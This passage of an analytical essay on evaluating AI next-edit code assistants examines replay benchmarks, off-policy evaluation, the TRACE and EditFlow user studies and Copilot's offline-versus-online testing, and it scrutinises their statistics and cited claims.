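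*Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) scored cases that called for an edit separately from cases that did not. Its best model made the right edit in 50.00% of the first group and left the code alone in 96.40% of the second. The model already in use scored 45.90% and 91.73%. If an edit were due at 5% of moments, and every failure to make the right edit meant a wrong suggestion, about 30% of the best model's suggestions would be right, compared with about 18% for the model already in use.

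In ByteDance's A/B experiment, the acceptance rate was 23.8% for the old model and 24.0% for the new one. The comparison is rough because the 5% is a guess, the deployed model may not have been the version with the best offline scores, and developers accept or reject suggestions for reasons other than correctness. Xu and colleagues also excluded suggestions that developers rejected almost at once, which probably removed some of the needless interruptions. Still, the acceptance rate barely changed even though unwanted edits in the offline test fell by more than half, from 8.3% to 3.6% of quiet moments.

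### What a finished commit gives away

A finished commit also contains information that nobody had when the work began. Liu and colleagues give the assistant the commit message as a task description at every step of their replay. The message for the kitty commit includes the requirement that, with the keep-focus option, the change should "ensure active history list is not affected", so the assistant can search the project for code that handles the history. A developer starting work might know only that the program returns to the wrong window, and next edit assistants in an editor normally receive no description.

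Testers can easily measure this advantage by running the same items with the message, without it, and with a description written before the work started, such as the original bug report. If the score drops sharply without the message, much of the original score came from hindsight.

The recorded code contains hints too. Once the `launch.py` hunk is applied, the assistant can see the parameter's final name and, in effect, that the problem should be solved with a parameter. Some of this is legitimate, since a developer who had made that edit would have given a live assistant the same hint. But in the test, the hint always comes from a design that worked.

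Abandoned edits cause a subtler problem, because Git doesn't record work that the developer undid before committing. The commit for the kitty fix would look the same whether its author wrote the final version straight away or first tried another approach and deleted it. Every intermediate state that a tester builds from the commit leads to the finished fix, whereas a live assistant also receives requests during attempts that the developer later abandons.

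When a developer reaches a dead end, the most useful suggestion may be to undo an edit. *EditFlow*'s scoring always counts a proposal to reverse an applied edit against the assistant. This is reasonable in the replay, because every applied edit belongs to the final commit, but it would penalise good advice in live work. A test built from commits contains no mistaken approaches, so it can't show whether an assistant would recognise one.

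### Why editing logs cannot simply be reweighted

Recordings of editing sessions include the pauses and abandoned edits that commits leave out. If an assistant was running, they also include developers' reactions to its suggestions. If researchers could estimate from these logs how developers would respond to a new assistant, they would not need to run an experiment.

Off-policy evaluation is the name for methods that estimate the results of one decision rule from data collected under another. The basic method is the inverse-propensity estimator:

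$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

For each of the $n$ logged moments, $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ is what the old assistant did (which may be to show nothing), and $r_i$ is the result, such as 1 if the developer accepted and 0 otherwise. The old assistant took that action with probability $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$, called the propensity, and the new assistant would take it with probability $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$. Actions the new assistant would take more often than the old one therefore count for more.

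Suppose that 1,000 developers reach the same point, just after the first kitty edit. The old assistant offers the signature edit to 800 of them, who accept it 400 times, and the body edit to the other 200, who accept it 160 times. Its acceptance rate is 56%. A new assistant would offer each edit half the time. Each signature record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each body record a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the estimate is

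$$\frac{0.625 \times 400 + 2.5 \times 160}{1000} = 0.65$$

The new assistant should achieve this, because developers accept the signature edit 50% of the time and the body edit 80% of the time.

The method works because the old assistant's probabilities cancel. The old assistant takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$, and the weight divides by the same number, leaving $\pi(a \mid x)$. This requires $\mu(a \mid x)$ to be greater than zero wherever $\pi(a \mid x)$ is. Under this requirement, called the support condition, the old assistant must have had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

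Now suppose the new assistant offers the signature edit half the time and a fix that saves and restores the history the other half. The old assistant never offered that fix, so the log contains no reactions to it. The estimator returns 0.625 × 400 / 1000 = 25%, which would be correct only if every developer rejected the fix. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and more records from the old assistant would not narrow that range.

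Code-editing assistants routinely fail this condition. A suggestion can be almost any text at any place in a project, and an assistant that always shows its top-ranked suggestion gives that suggestion a probability of one and all others zero. If a new model writes something different, the log contains no evidence of how developers would react. Sessions recorded without any assistant are even less useful, because the only logged action is to show nothing.

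The problem is worse for sequences of edits because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old assistant would have made the new one's choice half the time at each of seven steps. Only one recorded run in 128 would match throughout, and it would carry a weight of 128. Estimates based on a few such runs vary widely. A tester can't avoid this by treating each step separately, because a different suggestion changes what the developer does next, as in the JetBrains experiment, where blocked requests led to extra ones.

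When JetBrains trained its trigger and filter models, logs from its existing models did not meet the support condition. A log collected with a filter running contains no reactions to the suggestions that the filter hid. De Moor and colleagues therefore had to switch those models off to collect data for new ones. This made the product noticeably worse for users, so the training set for the filter stayed much smaller than the one for the trigger. A company could instead show a random 1% of the suggestions that its filter would hide. That would satisfy the condition for suggestions the filter would hide, though each one shown could carry a weight of up to 100. It still would not cover text that only a new model would write.

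Another approach is to predict the missing reactions. Microsoft's "pseudo-online evaluation", described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, uses logged contexts in which developers accepted an earlier suggestion, rejected one, or saw no edit. An LLM judge rates the new model's suggestion in light of the old one and its outcome. This method can score suggestions that no developer has seen, but the score is the judge's guess, and the log is least informative when the new suggestion differs greatly from the old one.

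## TRACE: isolated edits, a replayed commit and real programmers

Liu and colleagues tested a next-edit assistant called TRACE on isolated hunks, on whole commits replayed step by step, and with people who used it to finish programming tasks. In the replay, it did about as well as Cursor. But on one of the programming tasks, TRACE users averaged just under four minutes, compared with sixteen for Cursor users.

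### From Coeditor to TRACE

Two earlier systems each handled part of the task. One, *Coeditor* (Wei, Durrett and Dillig, 2024), is a model trained to continue a change that a programmer has begun. The programmer selects a region of code, and the model proposes edits to it based on the programmer's recent changes. In the simplest test, the model filled in only the last changed line of an edit, and 60.4% of its answers matched the recorded line.

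To test longer edits, Wei and colleagues used a simulated developer, a program that follows fixed rules. It accepts every proposed line that exactly matches the recorded change. If none matches, it makes the first missing change itself. It then asks the model again, for up to six rounds. Coeditor supplied 46.7% of the changed lines this way and saved 28.6% of the keystrokes. Neither figure includes the effort of reading rejected proposals. The test also gives the model the region to edit, which the programmer has to find in live use.

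In *CoEdPilot*, Liu, Cai and colleagues added a search for where to edit. Their system picks the files that are likely to need changes, labels each line in them as one to keep, replace or add to, and then writes the new code. It uses neural networks for every step, even where an ordinary editor command could find the answer.

TRACE, from the same group, also uses those commands. In the TiDB example, the editor's "find references" command can list the lines that call `renewWithCapacity`. In TRACE, a small model called the invoker processes the latest edit and determines whether one of these tools applies. The tools can rename a variable or function, find references, or find near-copies of the edited code. If none applies, a neural locator searches the project for lines to change. A generator then writes the new code.

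### Isolated hunks

Liu and colleagues divided about 38,000 commits from 678 popular projects into training and test sets. They used a language model to remove commits with vague messages or several purposes, and to rewrite the remaining messages as fluent descriptions. The test commits are therefore tidier than most real work.

The locator received a window of code and up to three related hunks from the same commit, and its precision was 69.61%. The generator also received the exact lines to change. Its first candidate matched the reference edit in 48.02% of cases, and at least one of its ten candidates matched it in 57.05%.

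The locator gives one of six labels to every line and every gap between lines. Its 69.61% precision is the average across those labels, not the share of proposed places that were correct. Two of the labels mean "no change", which is usually correct because most code stays as it is. If precision on those two were close to 100%, the other four would average only about 54%.

### The replay of 500 commits

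The replay has four stages:

1. The test program restores the project as it stood before the commit and applies the first hunk that `git diff` lists.
2. The assistant receives the commit message and the edits so far, and ranks places for the next edit. A place counts as correct if more than half its lines overlap with a hunk that is still missing. If the assistant finds no correct place, the simulated developer picks a missing hunk at random.
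3. The generator writes ten versions of the new code for that place, and the program compares them with the reference edit. The simulated developer then applies the reference edit, whatever the generator wrote.
4. The second and third stages repeat until the commit is complete.

The 500 commits contained 3,211 hunks, which left 2,711 to predict after the first hunk of each. TRACE ranked a correct place first in 35.18% of steps. In 25.71%, its first suggestion was fully usable, meaning that the place was correct and the code had a BLEU score of 100. Here are its results beside those of CoEdPilot, which Liu and colleagues retrained on the same data:

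| Test | What the score measures | TRACE | CoEdPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated hunks, place | Average precision across labels | 69.61% | 48.42% |
| Isolated hunks, code | First candidate identical to the reference | 48.02% | 43.20% |
| Replay, place | First-ranked place overlaps a missing hunk | 35.18% | 11.47% |
| Replay, place and code | Correct place, and code with a BLEU score of 100 | 25.71% | 8.30% |

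The 69.61% and 35.18% figures are not directly comparable, because the first averages labels within a window and the second counts steps at which the top choice from the whole project was correct. The replay is still harder, and Liu and colleagues give three reasons. Most of the code in a project needs no change, so there are many more wrong places to pick. Fewer earlier edits are available as clues. A single edit seldom leads to all the others in its commit, and sometimes leads to none.

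The generator's scores, by contrast, hardly changed. When given the correct place to edit, it produced code with a BLEU score of 100 in 49.23% of replay steps, close to its 48.02% on isolated hunks. If the replay figure counts the best of the ten candidates, it should be compared with 57.05% instead, which is still a modest drop. Most of the extra difficulty therefore seems to come from finding where to edit.

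A component can score well on its own test but add little to the whole system. The invoker scored 93.49% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 35.50% for calling every tool after every edit. In the replay, though, its tool choices raised the share of fully usable first suggestions only from 24.70% to 25.71%.

The replay also favours TRACE. It supplies the commit message and accepts any missing hunk in any order, a rule that Liu and colleagues later tightened in *EditFlow*. TRACE took an average of 3.27 seconds to propose places to edit, and the accuracy scores don't account for that delay. The third stage is teacher forcing, which Liu and colleagues defend as an imitation of human oversight. They could compare that assumption with what people did in their user study.

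### Twenty-four students and three tasks

Cursor 0.46 offered no way to run the replay automatically, so the researchers applied each edit by hand. When Cursor's Tab feature suggested a next edit, they followed it. When it didn't, they typed the latest edit and a description of the change into Cursor's chat. Cursor's first suggestion was fully usable in 24.22% of steps.

The difference from TRACE's 25.71% is too small to mean much. TRACE's figure equals 127 out of 494, and the published rates for the other automated systems also correspond to whole counts out of 494, so the comparison probably used only 494 steps of the replay. With that many steps, each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

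For the user study, Liu and colleagues recruited 24 computer science students from three universities in China and Singapore and divided them into three groups of eight with similar experience. Each group used one tool. Every student had to reproduce three real commits, with up to 30 minutes for each. For each commit, they received a detailed description of the change, the first edit as a hint, and tests to check their work.

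The first task was to replace a loose check for web addresses, `"http" in XX`, with the stricter `XX.startswith("http")`. The second was to add an option that limits the amount of training data and pass it along a chain of function calls. The third was to add two inputs to Dropout, a component of the machine-learning library Keras. These are the mean times in minutes:

| Task | Edits needed | TRACE | CoEdPilot | Cursor 0.46 |
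|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stricter check | 8 in 5 files | 3.70 | 5.46 | 16.11 |
| 2. New option | 9 in 2 files | 9.65 | 13.30 | 16.59 |
| 3. New inputs | 5 in 1 file | 4.88 | 9.77 | 3.50 |

On the first task, the slowest TRACE user finished in 5.22 minutes and the fastest Cursor user in 13.68. Liu and colleagues tested the differences with a method for paired measurements, although each tool had its own participants. A Mann–Whitney test, which is designed for separate groups, gives the same conclusions when applied to the published times. TRACE users were faster than Cursor users on the first task (p < 0.001) and slower on the third (p ≈ 0.03).

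Liu and colleagues watched recordings of the sessions to find out why. On the first task, Cursor's users had to tell it which files to change, which took time when they didn't know. It also rewrote several files slowly, which broke their concentration. TRACE found the other places to change by looking for near-copies of the first edit. On the second task, TRACE's tools followed the chain of calls, while one Cursor user searched by hand, ended up in the wrong file and ran out of time. The third task suited Cursor because all five edits were close together. Users could move through them with the Tab key or have the chat make them all in one rewrite.

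The replay may help explain this result. Among suggestions counted as accepted, 38.46% of TRACE's were in a different file, compared with 8.82% of Cursor's. The overall rate doesn't show that difference because it gives an easy edit on the next line the same weight as an edit in a file the developer hasn't found yet.

The replay also left out much of the work that Cursor's users had to do. When Tab offered nothing, the researchers wrote the chat request, and when an assistant missed every correct place, the simulated developer went straight to one. But the replay scored one edit at a time, so Cursor's ability to make five edits at once didn't count.

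The study shows that two assistants with nearly equal replay scores can differ more than fourfold in the time users need for a particular task. It can't show which tool is faster in general. Only eight students used each tool, and experienced developers who know a project may find the right files without help. TRACE's developers also chose the tasks, and the first, a repeated edit spread over five files, suits a tool that finds near-copies.

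The results for Cursor are also old, so the 16-minute average is weak evidence about current tools. Version 0.46 dates from 19 February 2025, according to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025). Less than three months later, Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025) announced a new Tab model that could suggest changes across several files, which had been the main weakness in the first task. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

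### Users who accept wrong suggestions

The recordings also showed what Liu and colleagues call over-trust. During the warm-up, over 92% of participants gained confidence after a few correct predictions and began to accept suggestions less carefully. This happened with all three tools and at every experience level. When a test later failed, participants spent considerable time reviewing their earlier decisions.

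The replay's simulated developer catches every wrong edit immediately. In the user study, however, wrong edits stayed in the project until a test failed, and in the meantime the assistant could treat them as evidence of what the user wanted.

The group had seen something similar in its earlier study of CoEdPilot, in which nine students used that system and nine used GitHub Copilot. Liu and colleagues found that some participants introduced a bug when they changed a suggested edit to fit their own understanding of the task. CoEdPilot then treated the faulty edit as part of the history and produced confusing suggestions. Participants accepted 69.3% of the suggested edits and modified 31.6% of those they accepted, whereas the replay's simulated developer never modifies a suggestion.

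People can also trust an assistant too little. Two participants in the CoEdPilot study spent extra time checking correct suggestions. The CoEdPilot group was slower on average than the Copilot group on the first task (411 seconds against 324), though the difference was not statistically significant. A developer in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) searched Google instead of using a correct link from ChatGPT. That study found that developers often follow a "trust but verify" pattern, treating suggestions as drafts to review and change.

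This makes it doubtful that the 92% figure applies to developers in general. The students were working on somebody else's code and had tests to catch their mistakes, so accepting quickly and checking later was a reasonable strategy and may even help. *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* (Gardella, Bolton and Riggs, 2026) studied 27 novices using GitHub Copilot. The study did not establish that novices who trusted Copilot more beforehand followed its suggestions more, but those who followed them more performed better.

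Industry data are consistent with the idea that acceptance becomes a habit, but do not prove it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. Those developers may have grown less careful, or they may work on code that the assistant handles well. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

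## EditFlow: scoring against many plausible editing orders

A lenient test like the TRACE replay accepts edits that come too early, while a strict one rejects good edits that the developer made later. In *EditFlow*, Liu and colleagues try to avoid both problems by replacing the recorded order with a graph of plausible orders. They use the graph to score Cursor and Claude Code, and to build a filter that withholds suggestions that don't follow from the developer's last edit.

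### The graph and its four labels

Suppose a commit adds a time limit to a program that downloads files. The function `download()` calls `fetch()`, which calls `connect()`, and the commit has one hunk in each:

- A: `download()` passes a time limit to `fetch()`.
- B: `fetch()` accepts the limit and passes it to `connect()`.
- C: `connect()` accepts the limit and applies it.

For any two hunks $g$ and $h$, Liu and colleagues choose one of four relations:

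| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $g \prec h$ | Making $g$ naturally leads to $h$ | $g$ cuts a block of code and $h$ pastes it elsewhere |
| $g \succ h$ | Making $h$ naturally leads to $g$ | The same two edits, named the other way round |
| $g \sim h$ | Either one leads to the other | A and B |
| $g \perp h$ | No apparent connection | A and C |

These relations describe what a developer would think of next, not what the program needs to run. Developers often write a call to a function that doesn't exist yet, so an order that temporarily breaks the code can still be natural.

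The graph has a node for each hunk and an arrow from $g$ to $h$ wherever $g$ leads to $h$. A pair that works in either order gets two arrows. If $H$ is the set of all hunks in the commit and $P$ is the set already applied, the one-hop successors are the missing hunks that a single arrow reaches from $P$:

$$\mathrm{Succ}(P) = \{\,h \in H \setminus P : g \to h \text{ for some } g \in P\,\}$$

After A, the only one-hop successor is B, and C becomes one once B is in place. Liu and colleagues deliberately don't extend the relation from A to C because they assume that skipping a step breaks the developer's train of thought.

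Each suggestion then gets one of four labels:

| Label | Definition | Example after A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | A missing hunk that is a one-hop successor | B |
| Jump | A missing hunk that is not a one-hop successor | C |
| Revert | A proposal to undo a hunk already applied | Removing the limit from `download()` |
| Break | An edit that is not in the commit | Adding a limit to `fetch_all()` |

Like the lenient test, the graph accepts only the developer's own design, so every edit towards a different solution is a Break. Taken literally, the definitions are even stricter, because a suggestion belongs to the commit only if its file, position, old code and new code all match one of the commit's hunks.

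### The simulated developer's loop

The graph also guides the replay:

1. The test program restores the project as it stood before the commit. It picks a starting hunk at random from those with the fewest incoming arrows and applies it.
2. The assistant receives the edits so far, the current code and the commit message, and suggests one or more edits.
3. The program labels each suggestion.
4. If any suggestion is a Keep, the simulated developer applies one of them, chosen at random. Otherwise it applies a one-hop successor from the commit.
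5. The loop returns to the second step until the commit is complete.

The half-finished states in this replay are more realistic than those in the TRACE replay, where the simulated developer could pick any missing hunk when the assistant failed to find one. The replay still simplifies real editing, because the assistant has the commit message from the start, there is always another edit to make, and the simulated developer never accepts a wrong edit, unlike the students who trusted TRACE too much.

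### Inferring the order with a language model

People have to decide which hunks lead to which, so two of the researchers labelled 100 commits from 45 popular Python projects, working separately and then settling their disagreements. Each commit took about 20 minutes, and the whole job took 77 person-hours. They ended up with 1,747 arrows between 772 hunks.

To label more commits, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, write its own labelling instructions. The model first summarised the rules behind batches of labelled pairs. In each of five rounds, it then revised the instructions after reviewing pairs it had labelled correctly and incorrectly. The researchers kept the most accurate version. With it, the model agreed with the human labels on 87.26% of pairs from commits held out of the tuning, compared with 53.39% using DSPy, a general tool for improving prompts, and 53.27%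 using handwritten instructions.

These alternatives are weak baselines. The 100 commits yielded 2,901 labelled pairs. If nearly all the related pairs work in either order, as the tuned instructions imply for Python, the 1,747 arrows connect only about 870 pairs. Always answering "no connection" would then be right about 70% of the time. The tuned instructions still do better, but by about 17 percentage points rather than 34.

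An error rate of about 13% per pair also adds up over a commit. A commit with eight hunks has 28 pairs, so the model's graph would have three or four wrong relations on average. Each wrong relation can turn a Keep into a Jump or the reverse.

The tuned instructions treat two edits as "natural" neighbours if their changed lines refer to exactly the same function, variable or import, or if they make the same substitution in similar places, but not if they merely share a purpose. This works well for the time-limit example, but the instructions would usually class a code edit and a later edit to the user guide as unrelated, even though a developer may naturally move from one to the other.

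All the labelled commits are in Python, which reports a call to a missing function only when that line runs. Developers using languages with stricter checks may have firmer habits about what to write first.

Liu and colleagues also checked the instructions against the 500 edit sequences recorded at a technology company. Each log contains only one of the possible orders, so they counted only contradictions, where an employee made a move that the graph ruled out. The tuned instructions produced 30 contradictions, compared with 121 for the hand-written ones, which were the best alternative in a comparison that left out DSPy.

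A companion web page, *Auto-tuned prompt performance on human-labelled edit order dataset*, defines a contradiction as a move to a hunk that is in the same connected part of the graph as the last one, but that no arrow reaches from the hunks already made there. Going straight from A to C would be an example. A graph with arrows between every pair of hunks would be useless but would score perfectly under this rule, because an arrow would reach every new hunk. A graph with no arrows would be equally useless and also score perfectly, because no two hunks would be connected and the rule would never apply.

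The logs contain about 2,560 moves, so 30 contradictions is a rate of 1.2%. This low rate is reassuring mainly because there is also 87.26% agreement with human labels.

### Where the 68.81% figure comes from

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report that over 68.81% of recommendations disrupt developers' "mental flow". The figure comes from a replay of 50 of the hand-labelled commits with the command-line versions of Cursor and Claude Code:

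| Label | Cursor | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 28.23% | 34.16% | 31.20% |
| Jump | 9.84% | 7.82% | 8.83% |
| Revert | 6.45% | 6.79% | 6.62% |
| Break | 55.48% | 51.23% | 53.36% |

The 68.81% is everything except Keep. No developer took part in this replay, so nobody was there to be disrupted.

More than three quarters of the edits counted as disruptive are labelled Break, which means only that they were not in the commit. Some were surely mistakes, such as changes to a function with a similar name. Others may have been a different solution, or a useful addition that the original developer never made. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of each there were. If every Break edit had been reasonable, the disruptive share would have been about 15%. The true share is between 15% and 69%, and probably well above 15%, since the assistants had the commit message and could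 see the edits already made.

Only the 8.83% labelled Jump were correct but badly timed. A lenient test would have accepted these but still rejected the Reverts and Breaks. Among the suggestions that did belong to the rest of the commit, 22% came too early, which is a real fault but a much smaller one than the headline suggests.

The figure also doesn't describe the suggestions that appear while someone types in Cursor's editor. Those come from Cursor's Tab model, which runs whenever the developer types a character or moves the cursor, and they appear only when the model is confident enough. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' reactions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for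 showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. One model trained with a more complicated reward of this kind made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to reject.

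### What the filter gains and loses

The EditFlow filter works on top of an existing assistant. A language model with the tuned instructions compares each suggested edit with the developer's last one. The filter lets a suggestion through if the last edit leads to it or if the two work in either order. It ranks these suggestions by the model's confidence in its judgment of the order, and holds back the rest in case they fit better later.

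Liu and colleagues replayed 500 commits with and without the filter. For precision, they counted any suggested hunk that was still missing as correct, even if it came at the wrong time. They measured recall over the whole replay.

| Assistant | Precision, without → with | Recall, without → with | Seconds per request, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 33.02% → 42.42% | 40.01% → 37.97% | 65.09 → 67.12 |
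| Claude Code | 40.54% → 50.45% | 39.46% → 36.15% | 45.46 → 46.70 |
| CoEdPilot | 14.78% → 35.50% | 28.08% → 25.68% | 6.49 → 8.38 |

The paper's headline gain of 66.99% in precision is the average of six relative gains, one for each of three assistants on two benchmarks, this one and a smaller one. CoEdPilot raises the average because its precision more than doubled from a very low level. Cursor and Claude Code gained 21% to 28%, or nine to ten percentage points. Even after filtering, 46% to 63% of the suggestions on the 500 commits were Breaks.

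The labels for these commits are somewhat circular, because the same instructions produced both the graphs and the filter's decisions. To check this, Liu and colleagues repeated the replay on 25 commits with human labels. The share of Keep suggestions rose from 29.17% to 47.96% for Cursor and from 29.55% to 46.88% for Claude Code, much as before. Precision, which doesn't depend on the labels, also rose by similar amounts. The filter seems to remove more bad suggestions than good ones.

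The filter's main weakness, according to the paper's failure analysis, is that it considers only the last edit. In a commit to Home Assistant, a home-automation program, the correct next edit followed from the developer's second-to-last edit but had no visible link to the last one. The filter withheld it, and since no later edit led to it either, the developer would never have seen it. The problem can arise in any commit whose edits split into branches, because when the developer finishes one branch and should return to the other, the last edit has no visible link to the next one.

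The filter also lets through edits that make sense but aren't what the developer wants. A developer working on Zulip, a chat program, had removed the import of a class in one file and was about to rename that class in another. Cursor proposed deleting the class, and the filter let this through because deletion is a plausible next step after removing an import. Comparing two edits can't distinguish a deletion from a renaming when both begin the same way.

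Both failures matter more with real users. Once a developer has accepted a wrong edit, the filter compares new suggestions with that mistake and may favour those that build on it. But the filter also removes wrong suggestions that a careless developer might have accepted. Because the replay simulates a perfectly careful developer, it could make the filter look better or worse than it is.

On average, the filter adds 1.71 seconds and three cents to each request. The delay hardly matters when an agent takes 45 to 65 seconds, but it made CoEdPilot nearly 30% slower. Liu and colleagues argue that people generally don't find delays under two seconds disruptive, although the study they cite concerns conversations with virtual characters. For suggestions that appear during typing, even one second is a long time. The flow labels don't account for waiting, so a suggestion that fits the editing order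 is labeled Keep even if the developer had to wait a minute for it.

Filters can raise acceptance in live use without any information about the order of edits. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes one that uses typing speed, pauses and similar signals, but not the code itself, to decide whether to request a suggestion. After it was introduced at a research centre, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter blocked about 35% of requests.

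Filtering alone can't account for all of that rise. Out of every 100 suggestions, developers had accepted 18.4. If the filter had removed 35, all of which they would have rejected, the rate would have been 18.4/65, or 28.3%. The work people were doing or their willingness to accept suggestions may also have changed. Only nine developers used the tool regularly, and Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods instead of randomly assigning people to groups.

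### Thirty-two students, with and without the filter

Liu and colleagues tested their filter on 32 computer science students in four groups of eight. Two groups used Claude Code and two used CoEdPilot, with one group for each tool using the filter. As in the TRACE study, every student worked on three tasks taken from real commits.

The first task passes a new argument along a chain of calls in Sentry, a tool that tracks software errors. The second is the kitty commit. In the third, the student replaces a repeated condition in the security tool sqlmap with a call to a new function. These are the mean times in minutes:

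| Task | Claude Code, without → with | p | CoEdPilot, without → with | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentry | 7.51 → 6.88 | 0.20 | 9.87 → 7.00 | 0.03 |
| 2. kitty | 12.41 → 8.00 | 0.0004 | 13.09 → 6.57 | 0.0004 |
| 3. sqlmap | 4.14 → 3.53 | 0.22 | 4.41 → 3.82 | 0.24 |

The reported 25.11% saving is roughly the average of six reductions ranging from 8% to 50%. The difference was significant for both assistants only on the kitty task. With six comparisons, a cautious significance threshold would be about 0.008, and CoEdPilot's result on the Sentry task would not meet it.

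The kitty result is strong, but Liu and colleagues also use kitty as the example to motivate their method. A filter of this kind should help most with a task like kitty, which has a chain of dependent edits and similarly named functions. They chose the sqlmap task as a contrast and expected little benefit there, because its 14 edits are nearly identical and work in almost any order, so timing hardly matters.

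It is less clear why the filter helped. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to better flow, but students with the filter also viewed far fewer suggestions and went through fewer rounds with the assistant. Checking fewer wrong edits would save time even if the remaining suggestions came in an awkward order. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed another group whose filter removed wrong edits but ignored order.

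The times also fit poorly with the replay scores. With the filter, Claude Code's precision in the replay was 50%, compared with 36% for CoEdPilot. Students with the filtered Claude Code took 18.4 minutes on average over the three tasks, and those with the filtered CoEdPilot took 17.4. On the kitty task, the CoEdPilot group was faster by almost a minute and a half (p ≈ 0.03 in a Mann–Whitney test on the published times). The study was not designed for this comparison and the groups are small, so CoEdPilot may not be the faster tool. Still, Claude Code's higher precision produced no visible saving in time. Waiting may be part of the reason, since in the replay the filtered Claude Code took 47 seconds per request and the filtered CoEdPilot took eight.

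### Mental flow and the cost of interruptions

EditFlow's labels measure whether a suggested edit is in the commit and has a visible link to an earlier edit. They don't measure "flow" in the psychological sense, which is complete and enjoyable absorption in an activity. A developer could be deeply absorbed while ignoring many Breaks, or lose concentration over a Keep that takes too long to read.

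To show that losing flow wastes a lot of time, Liu and colleagues write that developers need an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to resume a task after an interruption. They cite *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), but that figure is not in the paper. In the experiment, 48 people answered emails, with and without interruptions from a supervisor asking questions. Not counting time spent on the questions, they took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and between 20 and 21 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for them.

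The 23-minute figure appears in an interview Mark gave to Gallup. It is the average time before people returned to interrupted work, counting only work they resumed the same day. They did not necessarily spend those minutes trying to regain their concentration. The figure is also a poor guide to how much a wrong code suggestion disrupts a developer, who may dismiss it in a second or two without leaving the file.

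Interruptions can therefore do harm that completion times don't measure. If the same is true of programming, completion times alone would understate the harm from badly timed suggestions, and researchers studying flow would also need to ask developers about stress and effort.

Liu and colleagues also present broken flow as a key reason for the 19% slowdown in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial gives little support for this. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, examined 21 possible causes, and lost flow was not one of them. The closest was waiting for the AI's output, which took 4% of developers' time and had an unclear effect. Unreliable output was among the five causes they considered likely, but that has more to do with Breaks than with Jumps. EditFlow's user study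 can't settle the question either, because every student had an assistant.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of an AI assistant's suggestions with 15 professional developers, who used it in their own work for five days. The assistant offered to improve their code when they gave it an unclear request, just after they declined one of its edits, and just after they made a commit. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers made after a commit and dismissed 62% of those made after a declined edit.

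Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit, it offered to explain or replace that edit. EditFlow's replay includes neither situation. Its simulated developer never declines an edit and then needs a different one, and the replay ends when the commit is complete, which is when developers in the field study were more receptive to the assistant's offers.

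## GitHub Copilot: offline scores set against live experiments

EditFlow's user study had 32 students and three tasks, whereas Microsoft can test an assistant on a random fraction of VS Code users. Its November 2026 report, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, compares five offline benchmarks with A/B experiments on 20 versions of one assistant. The benchmarks gave some indication of which versions would lead developers to dismiss more suggestions, but little indication of how much of the suggested code developers would keep.

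### From three models to one

Copilot used to divide its suggestions among three models. One completed code at the cursor, one proposed edits within a few lines of it, and one looked for edits farther away. The editor called them in a fixed order, starting with completion even when a correction would have been more useful. A single suggestion could take up to four calls. In one of Microsoft's examples, a developer has typed `Fa`, and the completion model extends it to `FastingPenguin`. A model that can also replace existing text changes `Fa` to `Fish`.

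Microsoft combined the models in two phases. Phase 1 produced a "2-in-1" model for near and distant edits, which still worked alongside the separate completion model. Phase 2 added completion, and the resulting "3-in-1" model replaced both. Paying Copilot users can now use it, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026). The main aim was to make the system simpler and faster without making the suggestions worse, so a live experiment that found no change could count as a success.

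### The five benchmarks

Simulation Tests, the benchmark of recorded workspaces mentioned earlier, contains reference suggestions that people have labelled bad (0), acceptable (0.1) or good (1). Its items fall into three groups: suggestions the model must make, suggestions that would be nice to have, and suggestions it must avoid. The total score covers only the first two groups, and a separate percentage covers the third. A model can therefore raise its total by making more suggestions, as long as some of them are good.

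Augmented HumanEval tests code completion. It removes part of the code from the short programming problems in HumanEval, an older OpenAI benchmark, and runs unit tests on what the model fills in. The missing part can be a single line, several lines or a random span, and each type has its own pass@1 score.

Output View Kind measures how often the model responds with ghost text, another kind of edit or nothing, and how much code it inserts. It doesn't grade the suggestions.

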